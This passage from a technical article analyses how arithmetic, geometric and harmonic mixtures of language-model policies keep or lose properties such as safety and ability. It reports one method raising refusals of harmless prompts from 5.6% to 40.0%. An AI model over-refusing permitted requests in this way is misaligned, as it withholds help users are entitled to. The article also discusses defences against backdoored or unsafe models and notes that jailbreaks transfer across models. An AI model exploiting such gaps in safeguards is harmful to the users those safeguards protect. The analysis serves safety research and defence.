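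However, a mixture can keep the odds between single responses within the range of its reference policies without doing the same for sets of responses. In the more extreme weather example, the odds of heavy rain against no rain are 0.98 for Rodrigo, 0.02 for Stefan and 0.14 in the geometric mixture. The mixture's odds of light rain against no rain are also 0.14. Both figures lie between the two forecasters' odds. But the odds of any rain against no rain are 1 for both forecasters and only 0.28 in the mixture. "No rain" remains the single most likely outcome, as it was for both of them. A developer who checks a mixture by comparing pairs of responses, the form in which DPO uses its data, could find no problem in any pair and still miss that the total probability of a category had fallen by more than half.

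### Shape and spread

A property can also concern the shape of a distribution over ordered outcomes, such as ratings from 1 to 3. A distribution is log-concave if the square of each inner probability is at least the product of its two neighbours, which rules out a dip between two peaks. Suppose A gives the three ratings probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both distributions are log-concave, but their arithmetic mixture, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, has a dip in the middle. Their geometric mixture, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, has no dip. A geometric mixture of log-concave distributions is always log-concave, because log-concavity is a linear inequality in log-probabilities and the geometric mixture averages log-probabilities.

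The harmonic mixture also preserves log-concavity, although *LLM-Prior* (2025) describes geometric pooling as the only pooling method guaranteed to do so and recommends it partly for this reason. A distribution is log-concave when the inverse probabilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ of any three neighbouring outcomes satisfy u₂² ≤ u₁u₃. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weighted averages of these inverses across the policies satisfy the same condition. The harmonic mixture is the rescaled inverse of those averages, so it is log-concave too.

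The arithmetic mixture's entropy is never below the weighted average of its references' entropies, so the mixture keeps any minimum level of diversity that the references share. It can, however, exceed a maximum that they share. *DemoPSD* gives this extra spread as another reason to prefer the geometric mixture, which it says produces a sharper target when teacher and student favour different tokens. In the vaccine example, the geometric mixture is slightly less sharp, with entropy 1.09 against 1.06 for the arithmetic mixture and 0.80 for the references. In other cases it is much sharper. If A splits its probability evenly between responses 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3, the geometric mixture always gives response 2 and has none of the variety of either reference.

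The next table covers properties that all references share. "Keeps" means for every choice of references and mixing weights.

| Shared property | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score within a limit | Keeps | Can lose | Can lose |
| Probability of a set of responses within a limit | Keeps | Can lose | Can lose |
| Minimum probability for one particular response | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
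| A response or set of responses is impossible | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Limits on the odds of two single responses | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Same most likely response | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| At least a certain entropy | Keeps | Can lose | Can lose |
| Log-concave shape over ordered outcomes | Can lose | Keeps | Keeps |
| High probability for some response, not necessarily the same one | Can lose | Can lose | Can lose |

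Statistical independence between two features of a response, and calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, do not fit any of these forms.

### The older theory of combining experts' opinions

Statisticians and philosophers who study how to combine experts' forecasts have also asked which properties the combination keeps. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the field and includes an annotated bibliography. Much of the theory is axiomatic, meaning that researchers list conditions a pooling method should satisfy and then work out which methods satisfy them. When the distributions being combined are reference policies, an "event" is a set of responses.

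All three mixtures satisfy two basic axioms. Unanimity preservation requires that if all experts hold the same opinion, the pool matches it. Zero preservation requires that if all experts give an event probability zero, the pool does too. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss a stronger, local form of unanimity, which requires that if the experts agree on the probability of one event, the pool gives that event the same probability, even if they disagree about other events. Arithmetic pooling satisfies this requirement, but the weather example shows that geometric pooling does not.

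Another axiom, marginalisation, requires the same result whether one merges outcomes before or after pooling. If Rodrigo and Stefan first merge the two kinds of rain, each assigns 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and so does their geometric mixture. If they pool first and then merge, rain gets 0.485. Dietrich and List credit McConway (1981) with proving that this axiom is equivalent to eventwise independence, which requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

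With three or more outcomes, arithmetic pooling with fixed weights is the only method that satisfies eventwise independence together with either unanimity or zero preservation. Dietrich and List attribute this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Its proof is short:

1. Let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for event A, and let f_A(x) be the pooled probability. If every entry in x is zero, f_A(x) is zero. Zero preservation requires this directly. Unanimity implies it too, because identical experts could all give A probability zero, and f_A depends on nothing else.
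2. Take another event, B, that cannot occur together with A, and let y be the experts' probabilities for B. Probabilities of exclusive events add, so f_{A or B}(x + y) = f_A(x) + f_B(y). Setting y to zero shows that f_{A or B} is the same function as f_A, and setting x to zero shows that it is the same as f_B. One function f therefore serves for all events.
3. This function satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and stays between 0 and 1. Only a weighted sum with non-negative weights does this. The weights sum to 1 because the pooled probability of all outcomes together is 1.

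The proof needs a third outcome so that x and y can vary separately. With only two outcomes, each probability determines the other, and geometric pooling satisfies eventwise independence too. Examples with only a refusal and an answer can therefore make the geometric mixture look more dependable than it is.

The theorem also rules out choosing the weights separately for each event. A developer might want to take the probability of harmful responses from a safe reference and the probability of everything else from a helpful one. If the safe reference gives harmful responses 0.01 and the helpful one gives the rest 0.90, the probabilities sum to only 0.91. Rescaling would make them sum to 1, but the pooled probability of harm would then depend on both references. For continuous quantities, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves that eventwise independence without unanimity or zero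 preservation allows one addition to the weighted average, a fixed distribution that has its own weight and does not depend on the experts. In a mixture of references, this distribution could give positive probability to responses that every reference excludes.

Researchers disagree about whether eventwise independence is desirable. Dietrich and List object that many events are artificial combinations, and see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that combination. The set of all harmful responses is such a combination, yet a developer wants to limit its total probability. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an argument against requiring the pooled probability to stay within the experts' range. If one doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure, their agreement might justify more than 97% confidence.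 This argument works because each doctor's confidence is evidence about a fact. A reference's probability for a harmful response only describes how often that model would give it, so if two references each assign it 1%, that is no reason to accept 2% or to expect 0.5%.

Unlike geometric pooling, arithmetic pooling with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether one combines the distributions before or after updating on evidence, so it lacks the property called external Bayesianity. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* states that only dictatorship satisfies both external Bayesianity and eventwise independence. The order stops mattering for arithmetic pooling if the weights change with the evidence in the right way. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem of Raiffa (1968) in which each expert's new weight is the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the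 evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The result is still an arithmetic mixture, so it keeps the guarantee for sets of responses.

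## Is a mixture of safe references safe?

A reference is safe for a given prompt if it gives the unsafe set a low probability. How low it must be depends on the harm. A developer might tolerate one rude reply in a hundred, but not weapon instructions at that rate. If all the references are safe, so is their arithmetic mixture, but their geometric and harmonic mixtures might not be. These can be much safer than the arithmetic mixture or much more dangerous, depending on what the references disagree about.

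### Two examples with opposite results

Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions and only two responses are possible, a refusal and a harmful answer. Reference A gives the harmful answer with probability one in a million, and reference B gives it half the time. With equal mixing weights, the arithmetic mixture gives it 25% of the time. The geometric averages before rescaling are √(0.000001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0007 for the harmful answer and √(0.999999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71 for the refusal, so the geometric mixture gives the harmful answer about 0.1% of the time. The harmonic mixture gives it about 0.0003% of the time.

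Now suppose that both references are safe but refuse in different words.

| Response | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in A's usual words | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Refusal in B's usual words | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| Harmful answer | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

The geometric average is √(0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099 for each refusal and 0.0199 for the harmful answer. After rescaling, the harmful answer has about half of the probability. The next table compares its probability in the two examples.

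| References | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe, one unsafe | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| Both safe, with different refusals | 2% | 50% | 98% |

The order of the three mixtures reverses between the two examples because the references disagree about different responses. In both examples, the geometric and harmonic mixtures take probability away from responses that the references disagree about. When one reference is unsafe, the references disagree most about the harmful answer, to which A gives almost no probability. (A correct answer that one reference rarely gives would lose probability in the same way.) When both are safe, they disagree about the refusals, and rescaling moves much of the refusals' probability to the harmful answer, just as it raised the probability of no rain when the two forecasters disagreed about the kind of rain.

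Both examples are artificial, and the second is extreme because each reference gives the other's refusal only once in 10,000 responses. The table below shows how the harmful answer's probability under the mixture changes as each reference gives the other's refusal more often. The answer's probability under each reference stays at 2%.

| Probability of the other reference's refusal | Geometric | Harmonic |
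|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 24% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 5% |

If each reference gives the other's refusal a probability of 0.01, the geometric mixture is still more than four times as likely as either reference to give the harmful answer. Adding more safe references can make this worse. If a third reference has its own refusal, and each reference gives each of the other two refusals a probability of 0.0001, the mixture's risk of giving the harmful answer rises from 50% with two references to about 76%.

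Protection against an unsafe reference also depends on the mixing weights. If the safe reference in the first example has a weight of only 0.1, the harmful answer has a probability of 45% in the arithmetic mixture, 20% in the geometric one and 0.002% in the harmonic one.

### A bound based on agreement

The agreement F, the sum of the geometric averages before rescaling, limits how much risk a geometric mixture can add. Let U be the unsafe set and ref_i(U) the probability that reference i assigns to it. The bound follows in three steps.

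1. Divide each reference's probabilities for the responses in U by ref_i(U). This gives a distribution over unsafe responses alone. Let F_U be the agreement between these distributions. Like any agreement, it is at most 1.
2. Put the totals back. The geometric averages g(y) of the unsafe responses then add up to ref₁(U)^w₁ · … · ref_K(U)^w_K · F_U, which is at most the weighted geometric mean of the references' risks.
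3. Divide by F to rescale:

G(U) ≤ ref₁(U)^w₁ · … · ref_K(U)^w_K / F

If every reference has a risk of at most 1% and F is 0.5, the mixture's risk is at most 2%. If F is 0.01 or less, the bound is at least 100% and doesn't limit the risk. In the example with different refusals, F is 0.0397 and the bound is 0.0199/0.0397, or 50%, which is exactly the mixture's risk. The harmonic mixture has the same kind of bound, with harmonic means in place of geometric ones. In the same example, its averages before rescaling sum to 0.0203, and the bound is 98%.

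A low F does not always mean danger. Keeping F_U in the calculation gives the exact odds of a harmful response against a harmless one. In the geometric mixture, these odds are the weighted geometric mean of the references' odds, multiplied by F_U/F_S, where F_S is the agreement within the set of harmless responses. If the references disagree as much about how to word a harmful answer as about how to word a refusal, the two factors cancel and the risk in the example returns to 2%. The risk grows only when the references agree more about harmful responses than about harmless ones.

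For many real requests, the opposite seems more likely. A refusal may take ten words, while harmful instructions may take several hundred, and long texts leave far more room for differences. The dangerous reversal is most plausible when the harmful response is short or fixed, such as "yes" to a question that should be answered "no", a slur, or a passage both models memorised from the same web page.

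Because log F cancels from the DPO loss, training does not show when F is low, and a developer has to estimate it separately. With two references, the developer can sample responses from A and average (ref_B(y)/ref_A(y))^w_B over them. In the example, a quarter of F comes from B's refusal, which A writes only once in 10,000 responses, so a small sample would probably miss it and underestimate F, which is at least the safer error.

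### What trained models do

Mixing in a safe model can make an unsafe one refuse more. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) took five models that often answered harmful requests, including specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and averaged each model's next-token probabilities with those of a small safe model. They did this only for the opening of each response, usually six tokens, and the original model wrote the rest. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

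The method averaged the two models' predictions arithmetically, then selected the most probable tokens instead of sampling, so when the safe model was nearly certain of its next word, the method usually chose that word. It also generated three openings and used another model to choose the safest. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the safe model with a version that had no safety training, refusals on one of the five models still rose by 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The safety-trained version added about 25 points more. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, refusals rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. Refusals of harmless prompts also increased. For Llama-3.1-8B, they rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on one benchmark.

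It is harder to establish whether two safe models can differ in their refusals as much as in the example. Some models do have their own fixed refusal sentences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected responses to 200 harmful prompts. Of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request", and the larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote "I can't assist with that request". Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, but they still differ in style. Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1%. If two models differed that much on the same prompts, this difference alone would limit the average overlap of their refusals to about 40%.

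An older measurement gives a tighter limit. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a benchmark of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", while a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". If these frequencies reflect the models' probabilities, their average overlap is at most 0.039 + 0.033, or about 7%. With equal mixing weights, however, F could be as high as 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the example. The counts therefore show that safe models can refuse in different words, but not that each model almost never uses the other's wording.

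Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text also put a limit on how much two models can overlap. Even a perfect classifier makes mistakes where two models write the same things. If their overlap is o, its accuracy is at most 1 − o/2, so an accuracy of a implies an average overlap of at most 2(1 − a). In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), classifiers distinguished pairs of chat models from different developers with 97.2% to 99.9% accuracy, which limits the overlap of whole responses to between 5.6% and 0.2%, depending on the pair. For different sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was only 63% to 86%, so their overlap could be much higher, up to 74% for the most similar pair. These responses came from ordinary conversations, not refusals, and the limits apply to the probabilities from which the responses were sampled. A low sampling temperature concentrates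 probability on the most likely tokens, which can make two models look more distinct than they are.

Models overlap much more on individual tokens than on whole responses. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, compared a reasoning model with a smaller one from the same family on 500 mathematics problems and found an average overlap of about 0.92 per token, with no decline as the text grew longer. If every token had this overlap, a ten-token response would have an overlap of at least 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, and a 300-token response at least 0.92³⁰⁰, or about one in 70 billion. The actual overlap can be higher because these products take the smaller of the two models' probabilities at every token. The overlap of whole responses takes the smaller probability only once per response, after one model's higher probabilities at some tokens have offset the other's at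 others.

Meng also found that overlap was lowest at words such as "wait" and "however", where a text can change direction. At these words it was about 0.79 for the related pair and 0.44 for models from different families. The opening of a refusal is probably a similar point, since two models that would both refuse may start with different words.

### A precedent from copyright

Low overlap has also caused problems in earlier work on copying. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) want a model to learn from copyrighted works without reproducing them. They divide the training data so that each work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two models. For any work, one of the two models was not trained on it and could reproduce it only by chance.

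They propose two ways to combine the models. One is the geometric mixture with equal weights. The other gives each response the smaller of its two probabilities, then divides by the sum of these smaller probabilities, which is the overlap. The second mixture's chance of copying a work is therefore at most that of the model that never saw it, divided by the overlap. In one of their examples, each model reproduces a different work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both share. The overlap is 0.5, and neither mixture ever copies. The models disagree only about the fault, as in the example with one unsafe reference. But for the two safe references with different refusals, the smaller probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0199, so the second method gives the harmful answer 99% of the time.

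Copyright protection can tolerate less overlap than safety can, because the chance of accidentally reproducing a text falls quickly with its length. Vyas and colleagues tested this with small language models, mixing them at each token. For the larger pair, the guarantee that uses the smaller probability weakened with each token by 7% of the models' average entropy per token. The chance of an accidental copy falls by roughly the full entropy with each token, about 14 times as fast, so the guarantee becomes stronger for longer copies. They call this interpretation crude because it relies on averages. The chance of a harmful answer doesn't have to shrink as the answer gets longer. If it stayed at 2%, a guarantee that weakened at the same rate would be worthless after a few dozen tokens.

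*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the formal copyright criterion and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, but not many prompts, or even one prompt that draws on a work's unprotected ideas. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that such a mixture is also hard to compute for whole texts, because rescaling its probabilities requires a sum over every possible response. Vyas and colleagues avoid the sum by having a model write a response and then accepting or rejecting it according to its probability under the other models. Consensus sampling builds on this idea.

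### Consensus sampling

As a practical alternative to the median mixture, Kalai and colleagues propose an algorithm that can abstain, meaning it returns no answer. It takes k models, the number s of them that the developer assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The developer does not need to know which ones are safe. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response.
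2. Compute the probability that each model gives to this response.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the response with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, start another round.

If the algorithm has not returned a response after R rounds, it abstains. A response is unlikely to be accepted if one model assigns it a high probability and the others assign it a very low one, but it is always accepted if all models assign it the same probability.

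The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing a given response is the average of its k probabilities, and multiplying by the ratio in step 3 gives the average of the s smallest. Summed over the unsafe set, this average is at most the average risk of any s models, including the s safest, because for each response the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from those s models. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times this bound. The result holds for every unsafe set, even one nobody can describe, and doesn't depend on overlap.

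Overlap determines how often the algorithm answers. Let Z be the sum, over all responses, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round returns a response with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R after R rounds. If two of three models are safe, s is 2, and the safe models have an overlap of 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 whatever probabilities the third model assigns. With ten rounds, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time, but the guaranteed upper limit on its risk rises to ten times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often has a weaker worst-case guarantee.

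The table shows the results for the two earlier examples with s = 1, the setting for a developer who trusts only one of the two references and doesn't know which.

| Rounds (R) | One safe, one unsafe: harmful / abstains | Both safe, different refusals: harmful / abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% / 50% | 2% / 98% |
| 10 | 0.0002% / 0.1% | 18% / 82% |
| 100 | 0.0002% / 0% | 86% / 13% |

With one unsafe reference, the algorithm almost always answers after ten rounds, and the answer is harmful about twice in a million times. With two different refusals and a single round, it gives the harmful answer 2% of the time, no more often than either reference, as guaranteed. But it abstains nearly all the rest of the time and almost never returns a refusal, so about 99% of its answers are harmful. Its safety comes entirely from abstaining, and each further round makes it more likely to give the harmful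 answer.

On a dangerous request, abstaining is as good as refusing, so 98% abstention does no harm. On a harmless request, however, two models may give equally good answers in different words, and the user gets neither. A developer who sets s = 1 tolerates these abstentions in exchange for protection against a reference that might be unsafe. If the developer trusts both references and sets s = 2, the algorithm accepts every response and becomes the arithmetic mixture, with a risk of 2% and no abstention.

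A mixed reference in preference training has no such option. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability that some responses lose because the references disagree goes to other responses, and the reward may then raise the risk further. If a developer could move the lost probability to a standard refusal, the geometric mixture's risk in the example would be 2%, its level before rescaling.

### Tests and limits

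Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary copies of an image model and a third source that hid a number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time, whereas consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe images.

| Method | Unsafe images | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source (arithmetic mixture) | 33% | 0% |
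| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, seeing no unsafe images is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The conditions were also favourable, because the two safe sources had the same distribution and so overlapped completely, while the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own image. In theory, Z is then about 0.5 and the algorithm should abstain about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6% of the time, which fits the results given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the algorithm behaves as expected when safe models agree, but doesn't test what happens when they differ.

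For language, the main obstacle is that even safe models can overlap very little on long responses. If the overlap is one in a billion and s = 1, the algorithm needs about 700 million rounds to answer half of the time. The guaranteed bound on risk is then about 700 million times the safest model's risk, which is useful only if that model's risk is extremely small.

The decline with length need not be this steep. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model adapts to the text so far. If the first half of a response uses one style of punctuation, a model that normally uses another will probably continue in the same style. Models also have fewer ways to differ when answers are short and tightly specified, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a common distribution, for example by having large models write short hints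 for a small trusted model that produces the final answer. They leave developing such methods to future work.

Agreement is also weak evidence of safety when models share a fault. If every model gives the same harmful answer to a prompt, consensus sampling will give it too. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreak prompts work on many models. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. An attacker who can ask repeatedly has a new chance of getting a harmful answer with each request, and some harms arise only from many interactions.

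*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to remove the abstentions. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If no response is accepted, it takes up to s rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum. In the paper's experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 76% of the time on average. It returned a response from a safe model in 13% of all cases, compared with 77% for the new method.

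This sixfold difference comes mostly from abstentions, which the comparison counts as failures. When ordinary consensus sampling did answer, about 52% of its answers came from safe models. The measure also records which model wrote a response, not whether the response was harmful. The unsafe models were simulated by altering a safe model's probabilities.

Removing abstention also weakens the guarantee. The new bound has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the risk of the response chosen after all rounds fail. The paper treats this term as negligible because R is large, but if Z is one in a billion, (1 − Z)^R is still almost equal to 1 after a thousand rounds. With a single round, the method returns whatever response it drew, accepted or not, so it is identical to the arithmetic mixture. For the safe and the unsafe reference, that brings the risk back to 25%.

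## Does the mixture keep an ability that only one reference has?

Developers often add a reference because it can do something the others can't, such as solve hard mathematics problems. None of the three mixtures is sure to keep all of this expert's ability. How much a mixture keeps depends on the expert's mixing weight and on how the other references distribute probability on questions they can't answer. A geometric mixture can stay close to a confident expert if the others spread their probability over many answers, but a reference that gives the right answer almost no probability can remove that answer from the mixture, even with a small mixing weight. The arithmetic mixture always gives the right answer at least the expert's probability multiplied by the expert's mixing weight, but often little more.

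### References that don't know the answer

Di and colleagues represent ignorance by a uniform distribution. Suppose a question has N possible answers, one of them right. An expert with mixing weight α gives the right answer probability q and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones. The other references have a total weight of 1 − α and give every answer probability 1/N. The right answer then has these probabilities:

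- arithmetic mixture: αq + (1 − α)/N
- geometric mixture: q^α / [q^α + (N − 1)^(1−α) · (1 − q)^α]

The table uses ten answers and an expert weight of 0.9.

| Expert's probability for the right answer | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The geometric mixture does better once the expert's probability exceeds about 0.76. Di and colleagues prove that exactly one such threshold exists whenever there are at least three answers.

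In the arithmetic mixture, one response in ten comes from a reference that guesses, so the probability of the right answer can't exceed 0.91, even if the expert gives it probability 1. In the geometric mixture, the uniform references multiply every answer's probability by the same factor, which rescaling removes. Their only remaining effect is that the expert's probabilities are raised to the power of 0.9, which flattens them slightly, like sampling at a temperature of 1.1. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, that answer is 891 times as likely as any particular wrong answer under the expert, and 452 times as likely under the geometric mixture. For a less confident expert, this flattening lowers the probability of the right answer more than the guesses in the arithmetic mixture do.

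Di and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why students forget less when they learn from teachers' scores on the students' own responses than when they imitate teachers' texts. But the calculation is based on the formulas, not on results from trained students.

Under both formulas, lowering the expert's mixing weight lowers the probability of the right answer. With equal weights and one uninformed reference, that probability falls from the expert's 0.99 to 0.55 in the arithmetic mixture and 0.77 in the geometric one. With equal weights and six uninformed references, it falls to 0.23 in both. The right answer is still the most likely one, because the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers, but a sampled response would usually be wrong.

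The number of possible answers also matters. With only two, the geometric mixture is better whenever the expert gives the right answer a probability above one half, so two-answer examples make it look better than it would with more answers. With 1,000 answers, the threshold rises to about 0.93. Text allows far more, since eighteen tokens with ten plausible choices each already give 10¹⁸ responses. If there is one right response and the expert spreads its remaining 1% evenly over 10¹⁸ wrong ones, flattening alone cuts the right response's probability from 99% to about 50%. This problem disappears if the expert can word the right answer in as many ways as the wrong ones, because flattening then favours neither.

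Real models do not choose every token uniformly at random, since that would produce gibberish. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distill What You Trust* that specialist models differ less from a shared reference on prompts outside their domain than on prompts within it. Outside its domain, a specialist may therefore behave much like the general model it came from. Suppose such a specialist gives the right answer a probability of 30%, the expert gives it 99%, and both divide the remainder among the wrong answers in the same proportions. With an expert weight of 0.9, the arithmetic mixture gives the right answer a probability of 92% and the geometric mixture gives it 98%. With equal weights, the probabilities are 64.5% and 87%.

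In this case, the geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the references' odds. The expert's odds are 99 to 1, with a logarithm of 4.6, while the other reference's are 3 to 7, with a logarithm of −0.8. A reference that gives a probability near 0 or 1 therefore moves the average more than one with the same weight that gives a probability near one half.

### References that rule out the right answer

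A reference that strongly favours an answer influences the mixture just as much when that answer is wrong. Suppose the expert again gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and has a weight of 0.9, but the other reference strongly favours wrong answers. The table assumes ten possible answers and shows how the mixture changes as the other reference's probability for the right answer falls.

| Other reference's probability for the right answer | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
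|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 97% | 47% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 89% | 86% | 0.00001% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 89% | 38% | almost 0 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 89% | 6% | almost 0 |

The arithmetic mixture gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, because the other reference's contribution can't be negative. Similarly, the mixture gives any set of right answers, however many wordings it contains, at least the expert's probability for the set times the expert's mixing weight.

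Di and colleagues prove that the geometric mixture has no such floor. If the expert's weight and confidence are both below 1, then for any positive level, however small, there is a second reference that gives every response a positive probability but brings the mixture's total probability on the right answers below that level.

A larger expert weight protects the ability much better, though. The geometric mixture gives the right answer a probability of one half when the other reference's odds against it equal the expert's odds in its favour raised to the power α/(1 − α), where α is the expert's weight. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 99%, then with equal weights this happens when the other reference gives it 1%. With a weight of 0.9, the other reference must lower it to about 10⁻¹⁸, and with a weight of 0.99, to about 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

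The harmonic mixture protects such an ability much less. At an expert weight of 0.9, the probability of the right answer drops to half once the other reference gives it a probability of about 0.001. Clipping the references' log-probabilities, as Le and colleagues do, limits this loss, but it also makes a safe reference less able to exclude a harmful response.

### Why such small probabilities are ordinary

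Di and colleagues caution that their extreme values do not estimate how often such predictions occur. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ is plausible for a whole response, though it would be strange for a single token, because small differences multiply over the response's tokens. For example, a correct solution and a wrong answer might each be 200 tokens long. If a reference gives each token of the solution 20% less probability on average than each token of the wrong answer, the solution is more than 10¹⁹ times less likely, even if no token has a probability near zero.

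*Open-MOPD* (2026) reports measurements from distillation with three teachers, each of which scored every token the student wrote. Disagreement, measured in natural-log units, exceeded 0.22 for 20% of the tokens, 0.49 for 5% and 0.83 for 1%. In a 300-token response with these proportions, the disagreements would add up to at least 18. If they were gaps in log-probability that all pointed the same way, they would amount to a factor of tens of millions in the probability of the response. Gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel. The largest disagreement at a single token was 30.58, which would be a factor of about 10¹³ if it were also a gap in log-probability.

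The paper concludes that conflict between teachers was too rare to be the main reason its student fell short. It also reports that removing the 1%, 5% and 20% of training tokens with the most disagreement lowered the total score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points. These losses are small, but they fit the idea that some of an expert's special knowledge is in the tokens on which other models disagree with it.

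### Blocking harm and blocking help

In the earlier example of a safe and an unsafe reference, the geometric mixture reduced the probability of the harmful answer to 0.1%. If the response is instead a correct proof that only one reference can write, and the references' probabilities are the same as before, the mixture also reduces the proof's probability to 0.1%. The formula uses only probabilities, so the result is the same whether a reference avoids a response for safety or lacks the ability to produce it.

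A geometric mixture can still suppress harmful answers while keeping helpful ones if the cautious reference assigns much lower probability to harmful answers than to helpful answers beyond its ability. Suppose a capable reference assigns probability 0.9 to a harmful answer on one prompt and to the right answer on another. A cautious reference assigns the harmful answer a probability of one in a million. The table covers two cases, in which the cautious reference assigns the right answer a probability of either 0.05 or one in a million. As before, the references divide the remaining probability in the same proportions.

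| Cautious reference's weight | Mixture | Harmful answer | Right answer, if the cautious reference gives it 0.05 | Right answer, if it gives it 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Arithmetic | 63% | 64.5% | 63% |
| 0.3 | Geometric | 7% | 66% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Arithmetic | 45% | 47.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | Geometric | 0.3% | 41% | 0.3% |

At a weight of 0.3, the geometric mixture is better on both prompts if the cautious reference is only unsure of the right answer. If the cautious reference gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, no fixed mixing weight can block the harmful answer and keep the helpful one, because the two always have the same probability. The right answer is more likely to have such a low probability when it is long.

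Blocking does the least harm when the references share the ability the developer wants to keep. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) uses blocking deliberately, as Vyas and colleagues did. Its models were trained on different protected works but can all write ordinary text and code, and combining them greatly reduced copying without lowering output quality.

### Measurements of accuracy

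Direct tests of whole-response mixtures are rare because the mixtures are hard to compute. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates them. Its method extends ten partial responses at a time, scores each based on the probabilities that both members assign to it, and replaces low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones. In most tests, the two members were the same model with different prompts, weighted equally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five of these tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MMLU of multiple-choice questions.

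| Task and model | Weaker prompt | Better prompt | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 72.1 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 66.8 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| GSM8K, Phi | 5.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 33.1 |
| MMLU, Llama | 45.5 | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Word sorting, Qwen | 4.5 | 13.6 | 9.6 | 15.8 |

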